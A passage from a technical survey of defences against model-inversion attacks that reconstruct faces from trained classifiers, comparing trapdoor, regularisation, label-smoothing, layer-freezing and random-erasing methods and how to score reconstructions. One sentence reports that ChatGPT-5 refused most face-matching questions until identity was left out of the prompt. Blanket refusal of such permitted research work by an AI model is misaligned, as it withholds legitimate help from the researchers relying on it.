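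The detector flagged 78.68% of PLG-MI's reconstructions and more than 89% of those from GMI and KED-MI. This is good evidence that most of the searches ended at trapdoors, since reconstructions that failed for other reasons should have been flagged about as often as ordinary photographs. But about 21% of PLG-MI's reconstructions went unflagged and only about 6% showed the right person, so at least 15% failed without being flagged. Either the detector missed some triggers or those searches failed for another reason.

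### How faint and how well hidden the triggers must be

Liu and Chen also varied the design one part at a time. Most of these results come from a single classifier per setting, and results vary enough between seeds that differences of a few points mean little, though some of the differences are far larger.

The table compares the results when the defender leaves the triggers at their random starting values, adjusts them only to suit the classifier, or also adjusts them to get past the discriminator.

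| Triggers | Test accuracy | KED-MI | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 76.03% | 0.08% | 90.92% |
| Adjusted for the classifier | 83.38% | 0.50% | 89.44% |
| Adjusted for the classifier and the discriminator | 81.37% | 9.24% | 6.23% |

Fixed triggers lower test accuracy by ten points, presumably because random patterns are harder to learn, and adjusting the triggers for the classifier recovers most of this loss. Neither version does much against PLG-MI unless the discriminator is added, which fits the theorem's emphasis on naturalness. But the discriminator also appears to make the defence worse against KED-MI. Liu and Chen attribute this to KED-MI's weaker generator, which can't produce the fine adjustments that a well-hidden trigger requires. A defender who knew that the attacker would use KED-MI would do better without the discriminator, but defenders rarely know this.

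The blend ratio has an even sharper effect. The second column gives the largest possible change to a pixel, out of 256 brightness levels.

| $\alpha$ | Largest change | Test accuracy | KED-MI | PLG-MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 83.18% | 34.54% | 89.40% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 84.14% | 35.06% | 93.86% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 83.08% | 6.04% | 1.92% |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 81.37% | 9.24% | 6.23% |

When $\alpha$ is lowered from 0.05 to 0.03, the defence against PLG-MI goes from almost useless to almost complete, while test accuracy hardly changes. A defender who chose $\alpha$ based on test accuracy would probably pick 0.05 and get almost no protection against PLG-MI. The trapdoor would also seem to be working, because the classifier would still respond to the trigger.

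The shape of the trigger also matters. Shan and colleagues' trapdoors are five small squares scattered over the image. Liu and Chen tried these with their own blend ratio, loss weight, trigger adjustment and random cropping, and PLG-MI still reached 90.94%. A patch covers only a few pixels, so each pixel has to carry more of the signal, and a crop can remove the patch entirely.

Random cropping and rotation during training mainly make the defence more reliable. With fewer of these changes, some classifiers resisted PLG-MI, but most remained vulnerable. Applying a single kind of change in 87.5% of cases instead of 50% also helped. Liu and Chen removed outlying runs before averaging these results, so a defence trained with few changes can probably be more erratic than the averages show.

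The defense is less sensitive to the loss weight $\beta$. Even at 0.02, a tenth of the usual value, PLG-MI's attack accuracy was 23.84% and KED-MI's was 10.78%, while the classifier's test accuracy was 84.01%. Larger weights generally lowered PLG-MI's accuracy further, although it was 30.30% at 0.05. KED-MI's accuracy showed no clear trend.

None of these settings can be relied on to work for a new classifier. When Liu and Chen moved to larger CelebA images and the PPA attack, their standard settings left attack accuracy on ResNet-152 at 65.93%, compared with 80.61% for an undefended model. They then raised $\beta$ to 0.5 and lowered $\alpha$ to 0.007, the smallest value at which the classifier could still tell triggered images from ordinary ones. Attack accuracy dropped to 0.25%, and test accuracy was three points lower than the undefended model's. A defender can use this rule for choosing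 $\alpha$ without running an attack, but it doesn't guarantee a strong defense. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* reports a test of Trap-MID on FaceScrub with the same network, attack, and values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, in which attack accuracy was 40%.

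## Training changes that need no decoys

Trap-MID lowers test accuracy by up to five points, and a defender has to retune it for each new network. Other defences change the loss, the labels, the images or the network so that the trained classifier gives less guidance to an inversion attack, without trying to lead the attacker to a false face. They also cover every label at once. A misleading defence is worth using only if it does better than these.

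### MID and BiDO

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, introduced MID, which adds one penalty to ordinary training:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, I(X; \hat{Y})$$

$I(X;\hat{Y})$ is the mutual information between the image and the classifier's output, or how much the output reduces uncertainty about the image. It is zero if every image gets the same output. But the owner and the attacker both need outputs that vary with the face. A classifier that names each of 1,000 equally common people correctly and with certainty has a mutual information of at least ln 1,000, or 6.91. If $\lambda$ is large enough to push the mutual information below that, the classifier must become less accurate or less certain.

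BiDO, short for bilateral dependency optimisation, moves the penalty inside the network:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_x\, d(X, H) - \lambda_y\, d(H, Y)$$

Here $H$ is the network's internal features and $d$ measures statistical dependence. The first penalty discourages features that depend closely on the image, and the last term rewards features that depend on the label, which recovers some accuracy. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Robustness*, object that the penalties in both methods work against the classification loss. They add that BiDO needs an extensive search for its two weights and is sensitive to small changes in them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* disputes that lower dependence is what protects the photographs.

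Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, ran PPA against both methods and against two kinds of label smoothing, all on ResNet-152. Besides attack accuracy, they report an extraction score, which measures how often a new classifier trained only on the reconstructions recognises the genuine training photographs. A lower score means better privacy.

| Training | FaceScrub test accuracy | FaceScrub attack accuracy | FaceScrub extraction | CelebA test accuracy | CelebA attack accuracy | CelebA extraction |
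|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.3% | 61.2% | 87.1% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| MID | 91.1% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 80.4% | 78.0% | 70.9% |
| BiDO | 87.1% | 45.4% | 59.3% | 79.9% | 63.7% | 60.6% |
| Positive smoothing | 97.4% | 95.2% | 71.0% | 95.1% | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| Negative smoothing | 91.5% | 14.3% | 16.5% | 83.6% | 26.4% | 7.1% |

MID did badly. It lowered test accuracy more than attack accuracy, and its extraction score went up. BiDO halved PPA's accuracy on FaceScrub and lowered test accuracy by nearly eight points, but its extraction score hardly changed. So even though the evaluation classifier no longer recognised many of the reconstructions, the full set still held most of what distinguishes these people from each other. Struppek and colleagues ran only one attack on each classifier, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

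### Negative label smoothing

Ordinary training uses a label vector with a 1 for the correct person and zeros elsewhere. Label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, mixes this vector $y$ with equal weight on all $C$ labels:

$$y' = (1-s)\,y + \frac{s}{C}$$

With three labels and $s = 0.3$, Anna's vector (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Struppek and colleagues make $s$ negative. With $s = -0.3$, the vector becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). These values are no longer probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss penalises any confidence in Ben or Carla more heavily than usual.

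The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the confidence minus the label value, $p_k - y'_k$. With 1,000 labels and the $s = -0.05$ that Struppek and colleagues use, the correct label's value is about 1.05, but confidence cannot exceed 1. At a confidence of 0.999, the slope is 0.001 in magnitude with ordinary labels but 0.051 with negative smoothing, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. The loss has no lower limit, which is the same hazard as in maximising cross-entropy on reconstructions. Struppek and colleagues therefore train the first epochs (passes through the data) without smoothing and introduce it gradually.

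The resulting classifier is nearly certain about almost everything, which flattens the slope that an attack follows. For a face somewhat like Anna's, the lock's logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 0.844, and the attacker's slope at her logit is 0.156. If training makes every logit five times as large, the same face has logits of 20, 10 and 5, and the slope drops to about 0.00005. The larger logits also respond five times as strongly to changes in the face, but the slope with respect to the face is still nearly 700 times smaller.

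Struppek and colleagues illustrate this with a toy classifier that sorts points on a plane into three classes. The attack starts with a point from one class and moves it until the classifier is more than 95% confident that it belongs to another.

- With ordinary labels, it took 763 steps and stopped 3.23 units from the nearest training point of the class it was after.
- With $s = 0.05$, it took 3,113 steps but stopped only 0.65 units away, because the classifier was highly confident only near its training data.
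- With $s = -0.05$, it was finished after 53 steps, just across the boundary and far from any training point.

Vanishing gradients can't fully explain the face results, since PPA's Poincaré loss was chosen to avoid them. The classifier's confidence scores have probably also stopped being a useful guide to likeness. If a poor likeness of Anna scores almost as high as a good one, PPA's final selection by confidence has little basis for picking the good one.

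The defence lowered test accuracy by about 3.5 points on each dataset, and attack accuracy by 80 points on FaceScrub and 55 on CelebA. It worked better when each person had more training photographs, which is a drawback for a company with only a handful per employee. Liu and Chen also found that PLG-MI's reconstructions from such a classifier looked unnatural but still revealed sex, skin tone and hairstyle, and the attack succeeded 89% of the time.

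Many standard training recipes include positive smoothing, which raised attack accuracy by 11 points on CelebA. It did the most harm when photographs were scarce. Before adding any defence, a defender should check that the existing recipe doesn't use it.

### TL-DMI: freezing the early layers

The owner of an image classifier often starts with a network pretrained on a large public dataset, then fine-tunes all of it on private photographs. In TL-DMI, Ho and colleagues keep the pretraining but freeze the early layers and fine-tune only the last few on the private photographs. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, and the only new setting is the number of layers to fine-tune. For example, an owner can pretrain a VGG-16 network on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, then fine-tune its last layers on the faces in CelebA.

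Early layers mostly detect edges and patches of colour, which are much the same in any photograph, so freezing them should reduce accuracy only slightly. Ho and colleagues test whether these layers matter to an attacker using Fisher information, which measures how important each weight is to a task. They compute it once for classifying private photographs and once for inversion, where the loss is the distance between a reconstruction's features and the average features of the target person's photographs. The last layers mattered most for classification and the first few for inversion.

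This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every image passes through the early layers, so changing them would disturb the features of a reconstruction whether or not they hold anything private. Ho and colleagues ran a more direct and convincing experiment. They varied how many parameters the private data could change and compared classifiers at the same test accuracy. Attack accuracy was lower when fewer parameters were trained on private photographs. Matching the test accuracy matters because a classifier that has learned less about everyone also leaks less.

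They report a better balance of accuracy and leakage than MID or BiDO, and their experiments cover seven attacks and nine network designs. Protection was stronger when the public images were less like the private ones. The defender therefore faces a trade-off, because a network already trained on faces would normally be a better starting point for a face classifier.

### Random erasing

Another defence leaves the network and the loss alone and covers up part of every training photograph. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, call it MIDRE. Each time a photograph comes up in training, the procedure is:

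1. Draw the share of the image to erase, between 10% and a maximum that the defender sets.
2. Place a square of that area at random, and draw again if it runs over the edge.
3. Fill the square with a flat average colour and train on the result with the usual label.

On an image 64 pixels wide, erasing 20% means a square about 29 pixels wide. The maximum share is the only setting to choose.

Random erasing began as a way to help classifiers recognize partly hidden objects, so it need not hurt accuracy. Tran and colleagues kept the erased share of each image fixed and compared the results with those of ordinary training. The changes are in percentage points.

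| Images | Share erased | Change in test accuracy | Change in attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution, first set-up | 20% | −2.76 | −29.20 |
| Low resolution, second set-up | 20% | −3.92 | −15.47 |
| High resolution, first set-up | 50% | +0.37 | −69.39 |
| High resolution, second set-up | 40% | +1.83 | −60.92 |

In the last row, attack accuracy fell from 88.67% to 27.75% while the model's classification accuracy rose slightly. That effect on classification accuracy is hard for a decoy method to match, although more than a quarter of the reconstructions still showed the right person. In another set-up, the attack accuracy of LOMMA combined with KED-MI fell by 39.93 points, while test accuracy fell by less than four points.

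Tran and colleagues attribute the protection to a mismatch between features. An attack tends to produce images whose features match those of the training images, which here are faces with a square missing. Whole photographs of the same person have somewhat different features, so the reconstruction doesn't match them, but those features are still far enough from other people's for the classifier to get the label right. In a plot of the three groups of features, reconstructions overlap the erased photographs more than the whole ones. Stronger evidence comes from training for fewer epochs, which also shows the network fewer private pixels but protected less well than erasing did.

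Part of the effect at high erasure rates may have a simpler cause. A square that fits inside the image and covers more than a quarter of it always covers the centre. When the erased share is fixed at 40%, a central block of about 7% of the image never appears in training, and at 50% the block grows to 17%. If the photographs are aligned and nothing shifts them before the erasing, the classifier never trains on the middle of anyone's face. The actual defence varies the share from 10% upwards, so the centre sometimes appears, and the figures for fixed shares may not apply exactly.

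### Compressing the last layer: LoFt and CALoR

LoFt (Fang et al., 2026), short for low-rank feature filtering, changes the layer that turns features into logits. A matrix $A$ shortens the list of features $h$ considerably, tanh is applied to each number in the shorter list, and a matrix $B$ computes the logits from that list alone, giving $z = B\tanh(Ah)$.

The short list limits how much information about a face can reach the output. The tanh function, which keeps every number between −1 and 1, also weakens the slope the attacker follows. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3, so a search working backwards through it at that input loses about 99% of its signal. LOMMA and PLG-MI use logits to avoid the fading slope of the softmax, but this doesn't help here because the tanh comes before the logits. Removing the skip connections in the network's final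 stage also reduces leakage, but Tran and colleagues find that this struggles to achieve a competitive balance with accuracy.

The earlier version of the LoFt paper, CALoR, paired the compressed layer with a loss that trains the classifier towards a confidence of about 0.9, instead of 1, on private photographs. NetGuard also lowers confidence, but on reconstructions. Genuine photographs have to keep their labels, so CALoR can lower their confidence only a little. At its target of 0.905, a face just like Anna's photograph has an identity loss of 0.10, close to the zero that the attacker aims for. NetGuard's loss can push the confidence of a reconstruction of Anna down to 0.05, where the identity loss is 3.00. However, CALoR needs no shadow attack, covers everyone, and doesn't require the classifier to treat a reconstruction differently from a photograph.

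CALoR's loss is also hard to reconcile with the results on label smoothing. Positive smoothing with $s = 0.1$ gives the correct label a target of 0.9, almost the same number as in CALoR's loss, and it made PPA more successful. One difference is that smoothing spreads the other 0.1 evenly over the labels, while CALoR's loss doesn't specify where it goes. It is unclear whether this difference is enough to make CALoR's loss a defence when smoothing helps the attack. However, CALoR doesn't rely on this loss alone, and its paper stresses how effective the compressed layer is.

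### Choosing a method, and adding decoys to it

The table sets these methods beside the misleading ones.

| Method | Training it needs | Extra data | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetGuard | Fine-tuning a finished classifier | Public faces labelled by identity | One chosen person |
| Data-Centric Defense | Full training | Photographs of a surrogate | A few chosen people |
| Trap-MID | Full training | None | Everyone |
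| MID, BiDO | Full training | None | Everyone |
| Negative smoothing | Full training | None | Everyone |
| TL-DMI | Fine-tuning the last layers | A public set for the first stage | Everyone |
| Random erasing | Full training | None | Everyone |
| LoFt | Retraining with a new last layer | None | Everyone |

A company that already has a working classifier and can't retrain it can use only NetGuard or a dummy model. TL-DMI won't help if the early layers have already learned from the private photographs, because freezing them doesn't remove what they learned. To use it, the company would have to start again from the public network. For companies that can retrain, training time is rarely the deciding factor. In Liu and Chen's tests on VGG-16, MID added no time to ordinary training, BiDO added one minute, negative smoothing added 20 minutes, and Trap-MID added an hour.

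Random erasing is the sensible defense to try first, since it has only one setting and can leave test accuracy unchanged. A defender who finds the remaining leakage too high can then add decoys. *Random Erasing vs. Model Inversion*, in its 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) version, describes erasing as easy to combine with other privacy techniques.

It should suit Trap-MID in particular, because the trigger is spread over the whole image. Erasing a fifth of a triggered photograph leaves four fifths of the trigger. In the rough calculation for 64-pixel images, the trigger's contribution would fall from 20 to 16, while the background variation would fall from about 8 to 7. Nobody appears to have tested the two together.

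Liu and Chen tested Trap-MID together with negative smoothing against LOMMA. LOMMA is a natural threat to trapdoors because it trains its imitations of the target classifier only on public photographs without triggers. A reconstruction that depends on a trigger therefore scores badly on those imitations.

| Defence | LOMMA with GMI | LOMMA with KED-MI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.60% | 79.47% |
| Negative smoothing | 48.90% | 77.67% |
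| Trap-MID | 41.63% | 61.25% |
| Both | 22.80% | 42.47% |

Adding negative smoothing to Trap-MID lowered the attack's success rate by about 19 points in each case, well beyond the spread between Trap-MID's random seeds. With KED-MI, smoothing did almost nothing by itself, so the two methods must reinforce each other. Perhaps an overconfident classifier is harder to imitate because its outputs for public faces contain little beyond the top label. Even against the combination, more than a fifth of the weaker attack's reconstructions succeed, and more than two fifths of the stronger one's. Each method alone also lowers this network's test accuracy by more than four points, so a defender should measure the combined loss before adopting both.

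Other pairings look less promising. NetGuard needs the network to learn different features for reconstructions and photographs, and Trap-MID needs it to pick up very faint patterns. Both probably depend on the early layers, which TL-DMI freezes. NetGuard's loss for reconstructions already has no lower limit, and negative smoothing would add a second such loss. A defender who combines the two should first replace NetGuard's reconstruction term with $-\log(1-p)$.

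## Judging whether a reconstruction shows the right person

Most comparisons between defences so far measure attack accuracy, so they are only as reliable as the evaluation classifier used to judge whether a reconstruction shows the right person.

The target classifier can't be used to judge whether reconstructions made from it show the right person. If the company saves a hundred reconstructions of Anna and then fine-tunes its classifier with NetGuard's loss, the classifier's average confidence that they show her might drop from 0.98 to 0.05. The saved images haven't changed, so they look as much like her as before. The drop shows only that fine-tuning lowered the classifier's confidence, as intended.

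A separate evaluator avoids this circularity, but it learned the same labels from the same private photographs, so it can share the target's mistakes.

### Wrong faces that the evaluator accepts

Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), from the group behind TL-DMI, found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that many reconstructions counted as successes don't look like the target. To measure this, they ran attacks, kept only the reconstructions that failed to show the target, and gave them to separate evaluators. As a control, they took the same number of natural portraits of other people and gave each a random name from the private set.

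| Attack and private set | Evaluator | Wrong reconstructions accepted | Control portraits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub | Inception-v3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| PPA, FaceScrub | MaxViT | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA | FaceNet | 97.55% | 0.00% |

Ho and colleagues explain the gap with adversarial examples, which are images that somebody has optimised to make a classifier err. In the familiar kind, called Type II, a change too small for people to notice makes the classifier switch to another label. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, described the reverse, in which a face changes a great deal but the network still recognises the same person. If $f$ is the classifier and $o$ an ideal observer, then $x'$ is a Type I example of the photograph $x$ when

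$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad o(x') \neq o(x)$$

A failed reconstruction of Anna that the target classifier still labels as Anna meets both conditions. The attack maximizes the classifier's confidence and doesn't measure whether the image looks like her, so it can easily produce such an image. Adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks that learned the same task from the same data, which would explain why the evaluator labels the image as Anna too.

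The formal match proves little, because every mistaken acceptance satisfies those two conditions, including an ordinary photograph of a stranger who looks like Anna. The argument therefore depends on the experiment, but the experiment's control is too easy to beat. A FaceScrub evaluator has to assign every face one of 530 names, with no option for "none of these". A reconstruction passes if it looks more like Anna than like any of the other 529 people, so a picture of another woman of her age and colouring might pass without any hidden artefact. The control pairs a random portrait with a random name, which will nearly always fail. A fairer control would use genuine photographs of strangers to whom the target classifier confidently assigns the attacked label. Without that, the experiment shows that evaluators accept many wrong faces, but not how many of those faces contain patterns that people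 can't see.

It is also unclear who judged that the faces showed the wrong person. Ho and colleagues attribute the labels to an "oracle", but for several other classifiers the false-positive rates exactly match those they calculate from a language model's answers. The 89.04% therefore probably depends on how reliable that model is.

### A language model as judge

Ho and colleagues propose replacing the evaluator with a multimodal language model. The model receives one reconstruction and four real photographs of the target, and answers yes or no to whether they show the same person. It is instructed to allow for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. Because the model was never trained to sort faces into the private labels, it should share fewer of the target classifier's mistakes.

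They chose Gemini 2.0 after a test on genuine FaceScrub photographs. Gemini answered yes for 93.84% of pairs that showed the same person and 4.41% of pairs that didn't. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of the questions. When the prompt no longer mentioned identity, it answered nearly all of them, about as accurately as Gemini. Judging 71,880 reconstructions with Gemini cost about $21.

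They then rescored 27 set-ups, covering five attacks and four defences. Attack accuracy as measured by the judge never reached 80%, even where the standard figure was close to 100%. The table shows five of the set-ups. The IF-GMI attack extends PPA by also searching the generator's intermediate features, and MetFaces is a set of painted and sculpted portraits. The last two columns give the evaluator's acceptance rate for images the judge accepted and for images the judge rejected.

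| Attack, private set, public set | Evaluator's attack accuracy | Judge's attack accuracy | Evaluator, judge said yes | Evaluator, judge said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, FaceScrub, FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% | 94.58% | 90.09% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub, FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 98.22% | 94.60% |
| IF-GMI, FaceScrub, MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% | 90.91% | 72.21% |
| PLG-MI, CelebA, CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% | 98.46% | 99.49% |
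| KED-MI, CelebA, CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% | 74.59% | 69.80% |

The last two columns are more worrying than the gap between the averages. With KED-MI, the evaluator and the judge give almost the same attack accuracy but hardly agree on which images succeeded. The evaluator accepted 75% of the images that the judge accepted and 70% of those that it rejected, so at least one of them must be poor at recognising likeness in these reconstructions.

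### How well the judge agrees with people

Ho and colleagues checked the judge on 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups. Four people rated each image, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. The judge accepted 95.16% of the images that people had accepted, but also 22.88% of those that people had rejected. It is therefore about five times as likely to accept a wrong reconstruction as a wrong natural photograph. The judge probably does worse on the 85 images that were left out because too few raters agreed.

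In another comparison with human judgement, the judge did clearly better than the standard evaluator, with a false-positive rate of 15.13% against 43.70%. But 43.70% is only about half the rates Ho and colleagues get for most attacks when they treat the judge's answers as correct. This suggests that the 89% figure is too high, although the two comparisons may use different mixes of attacks.

A defender can correct a judge's score for known error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical screening:

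$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of images the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of right faces it accepts, $q_0$ the share of wrong faces it rejects, and $\hat\theta$ the estimated share of right faces. With $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.77$ from the 215 images, PPA's $\hat p$ of 28.37% gives a $\hat\theta$ of about 7.6%.

The same correction turns the 1.56% for the MetFaces attack into an impossible −29%, because a judge that accepts 1.56% of all the images can't be wrongly accepting 23% of the bad ones. The judge's error rates must differ between attacks, so a defender has to measure them on reconstructions from the attack and defence in question. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when the judge barely separates right faces from wrong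 ones.

*Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025) also compares scores from Gemini, an Inception evaluator and paid human raters for one attack on four models trained to name the people in FaceScrub.

| Model under attack | Inception | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 37.62% | 61.01% | 56.93% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 14.62% | 47.92% | 57.22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.21% | 32.03% | 54.48% |
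| InternVL2.5 | 25.05% | 55.05% | 53.42% |

Here the standard evaluator counts far fewer successes than people do, the opposite of what Ho and colleagues found. Gemini's scores are closer to the human ones on average, but they range over 29 points, while the human scores range over four. Either the four models leak about equally and Gemini is inconsistent, or the raters were not very discriminating. Raters who answered a yes-or-no question carelessly would also produce scores near 50%, so a human study needs control images with known answers.

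The choice of language model matters too. In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) tested 27 open models on whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best averaged 81%, compared with 97% for a specialised face recognition network. On a test balanced by ethnicity, the same model was right 77% of the time for white faces and 60% for African faces. Licences prevented them from testing commercial models, and newer models may do better. But if a judge is more accurate for some groups than for others, it could make a defence look stronger for some groups too, so the defender should report the judge's error rates for each group.

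People also make mistakes when matching faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. *Face matching in a long task* puts the usual error rate at 10–20%, even for good photographs taken on the same day. Accuracy varies widely with the choice of raters. In a hard matching test in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students scored 82%, forensic examiners 90%, and "super-recognisers" (people with an exceptional memory for faces) 97%.

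### Standard and robust evaluators

An evaluator can also fail to recognize a real likeness. Smith and colleagues scored the same reconstructions with two Inception-v3 classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, the network learns from photographs with small changes chosen to fool it, so it relies more on visible facial structure. The table shows results for PPA against ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. A lower FaceNet distance means a closer match to the real photographs.

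| Target classifier | Standard evaluator | Robust evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.823 | 0.463 | 0.806 |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 0.676 | 0.934 | 0.758 |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 0.430 | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Trap-MID | 0.401 | 0.232 | 0.980 |
| TL-DMI | 0.151 | 0.131 | 1.088 |
| Negative smoothing | 0.105 | 0.069 | 1.217 |

Strong adversarial training appears to halve leakage when measured with the standard evaluator, but to double it when measured with the robust one. Smith and colleagues treat neither result as the truth, with good reason. The robust evaluator is less accurate on genuine photographs, with a test accuracy of 93.3% compared with 96.9%. It was also trained with the same limit on changes to each pixel as the strongly robust target, so the two networks may share mistakes in the way Ho and colleagues describe. Results from FaceNet,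 which was trained on other data, don't resolve the disagreement. Like the robust evaluator, FaceNet places reconstructions from the weaker adversarial training closer to the real people than those from the undefended classifier, but it places those from the stronger training further away.

Switching from the standard evaluator to the robust one lowers Trap-MID's score from 0.401 to 0.232, but it lowers the undefended classifier's score by a similar proportion, so the drop is not good evidence that many of Trap-MID's apparent leaks were false positives. Trap-MID leaks 49% as much as no defence according to the standard evaluator and 50% as much according to the robust one, so the choice of evaluator hardly affects its estimated benefit. The choice matters a great deal on CelebA with a DenseNet-169 network, where Trap-MID's score rises from 0.198 to 0.401 and the undefended classifier's from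 0.503 to 0.681, so the estimated reduction in leakage shrinks from 61% to 41%. All of these scores come from the standard attack, and simple changes to it raise most of them.

### What a lower score means for a misleading defence

Attack accuracy adds together reconstructions that show the person and reconstructions that only fool the evaluator. A defence can reduce either kind. Some invented numbers show how much this matters:

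| Per 100 reconstructions | Show the person | Only fool the evaluator | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30 | 60 | 90% |
| Defence A | 30 | 5 | 35% |
| Defence B | 15 | 60 | 75% |

Anyone who compared attack accuracies would choose A, which protects nobody, over B, which halves the real leakage.

Something similar happened when Ho and colleagues rescored four defences on a ResNet-101 trained on FaceScrub, again using PPA. RoLSS removes the skip connections in the network's final stage, while TTS trains with them first, then removes them.

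| Defence | Evaluator | Judge | Right faces that the evaluator misses, by the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% | 10.36% |
| RoLSS | 43.47% | 19.46% | 45.09% |
| TTS | 42.52% | 18.44% | 43.61% |
| TL-DMI | 34.17% | 25.09% | 57.14% |
| Negative smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% | 69.35% |

TL-DMI lowers the evaluator's score by 60% but the judge's by only 13%. Ho and colleagues suggest that a network with frozen early layers has different features from an evaluator whose layers were all trained on the private photographs, so artefacts that cause an error in one are less likely to cause an error in the other.

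The judge's false positives could make the benefit look smaller than it is, but probably not by much. The judge accepted 10.54% of the images under negative smoothing, so its false-positive rate was at most 10.54% if it was the same throughout. Subtracting 10.54 percentage points from both scores raises TL-DMI's reduction only to about 20%. The last column shows the opposite error. Under every defence, the evaluator misses far more of the images that the judge accepts, so somebody could still recognise some of the faces even when the score is low.

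None of these four defences uses decoys, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison for NetGuard or Data-Centric Defense. A decoy defence might well lower both kinds of success, since a search that ends at Dora's face should produce neither Anna's likeness nor the artefacts that usually accompany her label. But a drop in attack accuracy can't confirm that both fell.

A decoy with a known face allows a more direct test. If the defence works as intended, people who see the reconstructions for "Anna" should pick out Dora. If the images resemble neither woman, the defence has only disrupted the search, and a better search might still find Anna. Trapdoors have no face, so the equivalent test is to look for the trigger's signature in the reconstructions and check separately that the reconstructed face isn't Anna's.

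### A measurement protocol

A defender can combine these measures as follows:

1. Train an undefended classifier on the same photographs with the same settings. Attack both classifiers in the same ways, and save every reconstruction before scoring any of them.
2. Score the same images with a standard evaluator, a robust one and a face-comparison network that never saw the private photographs. For each, report its accuracy on held-out photographs and how often it accepts genuine photographs of lookalikes.
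3. Measure the FaceNet distance from each reconstruction to the nearest real photograph of the target. Give the typical distance between two photographs of the same person, and between the target and a lookalike, for comparison.
4. Put the images to a language-model judge with a fixed model version and prompt. Include genuine pairs with known answers, and count refusals separately.
5. Show a random sample to people, without telling them which classifier each image came from.
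6. Report every measure for each identity as well as the average.

Two studies used human raters to rank methods against each other, but neither shows whether anyone could identify the person from a reconstruction. Struppek and colleagues, in their paper on label smoothing, showed raters one reconstruction from each of three defended classifiers and asked which looked least like the target. For FaceScrub, raters chose the one from the classifier trained with negative smoothing about 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In *MIBench* (2024), 160 people chose the reconstructions most similar to five private photographs, and PPA's did best.

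A line-up can test whether people recognise the right person in a reconstruction. In *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks* (2022), 200 people tried to match reconstructions to one of five real faces and succeeded about half the time, against 20% for guessing. Those reconstructions came from the features that face recognition systems store, but a line-up works equally well for model inversion. For NetGuard, it could contain Anna, Dora and three people who resemble Anna, with "none of them" as an option. Without the lookalikes, a rater could choose Anna on hair colour alone.

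Human checks may also reduce the need for a language model judge, despite its low cost. Suppose the judge accepts 250 of 1,000 reconstructions, and people check a random 200 of the 1,000 and accept 25. The judge accepted 24 of those 25 and 26 of the other 175. Lee and colleagues' correction then estimates that people would accept 12.5% of all the reconstructions, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 20%. The 200 human answers alone give the same estimate with a narrower interval, from roughly 8% to 17%.

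A judge that makes this many mistakes is more useful as a supplement to human checks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator that starts from the human result and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on the sample that people checked. The judge can also screen images that nobody has time to check and pass on the ones it accepts.

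An attack's average success rate doesn't show how many people it exposes. Suppose an attack makes five reconstructions of each of 1,000 people, and 10% of the reconstructions are accurate. If the successes are spread at random, about 41% of people have at least one accurate reconstruction. If they are fully concentrated, only 100 people do, and all five of their reconstructions are accurate. The defender should report both the share of people with at least one accurate reconstruction and the share with several, since an attacker who keeps getting the same face has more reason to trust it.

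Li, Bai and colleagues found a similar problem with individual photographs in *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks*. An attack that recovers one photograph five times has the same average accuracy as one that recovers five different photographs. FID doesn't fix this. In one example, two sets of reconstructions recovered the same four photographs, but adding duplicates raised the FID from 18.29 to 27.52. The paper's method instead matches each reconstruction to its nearest private photograph and counts how many photographs have a match. This can show, for instance, that an attack recovers Anna both with and without her glasses.

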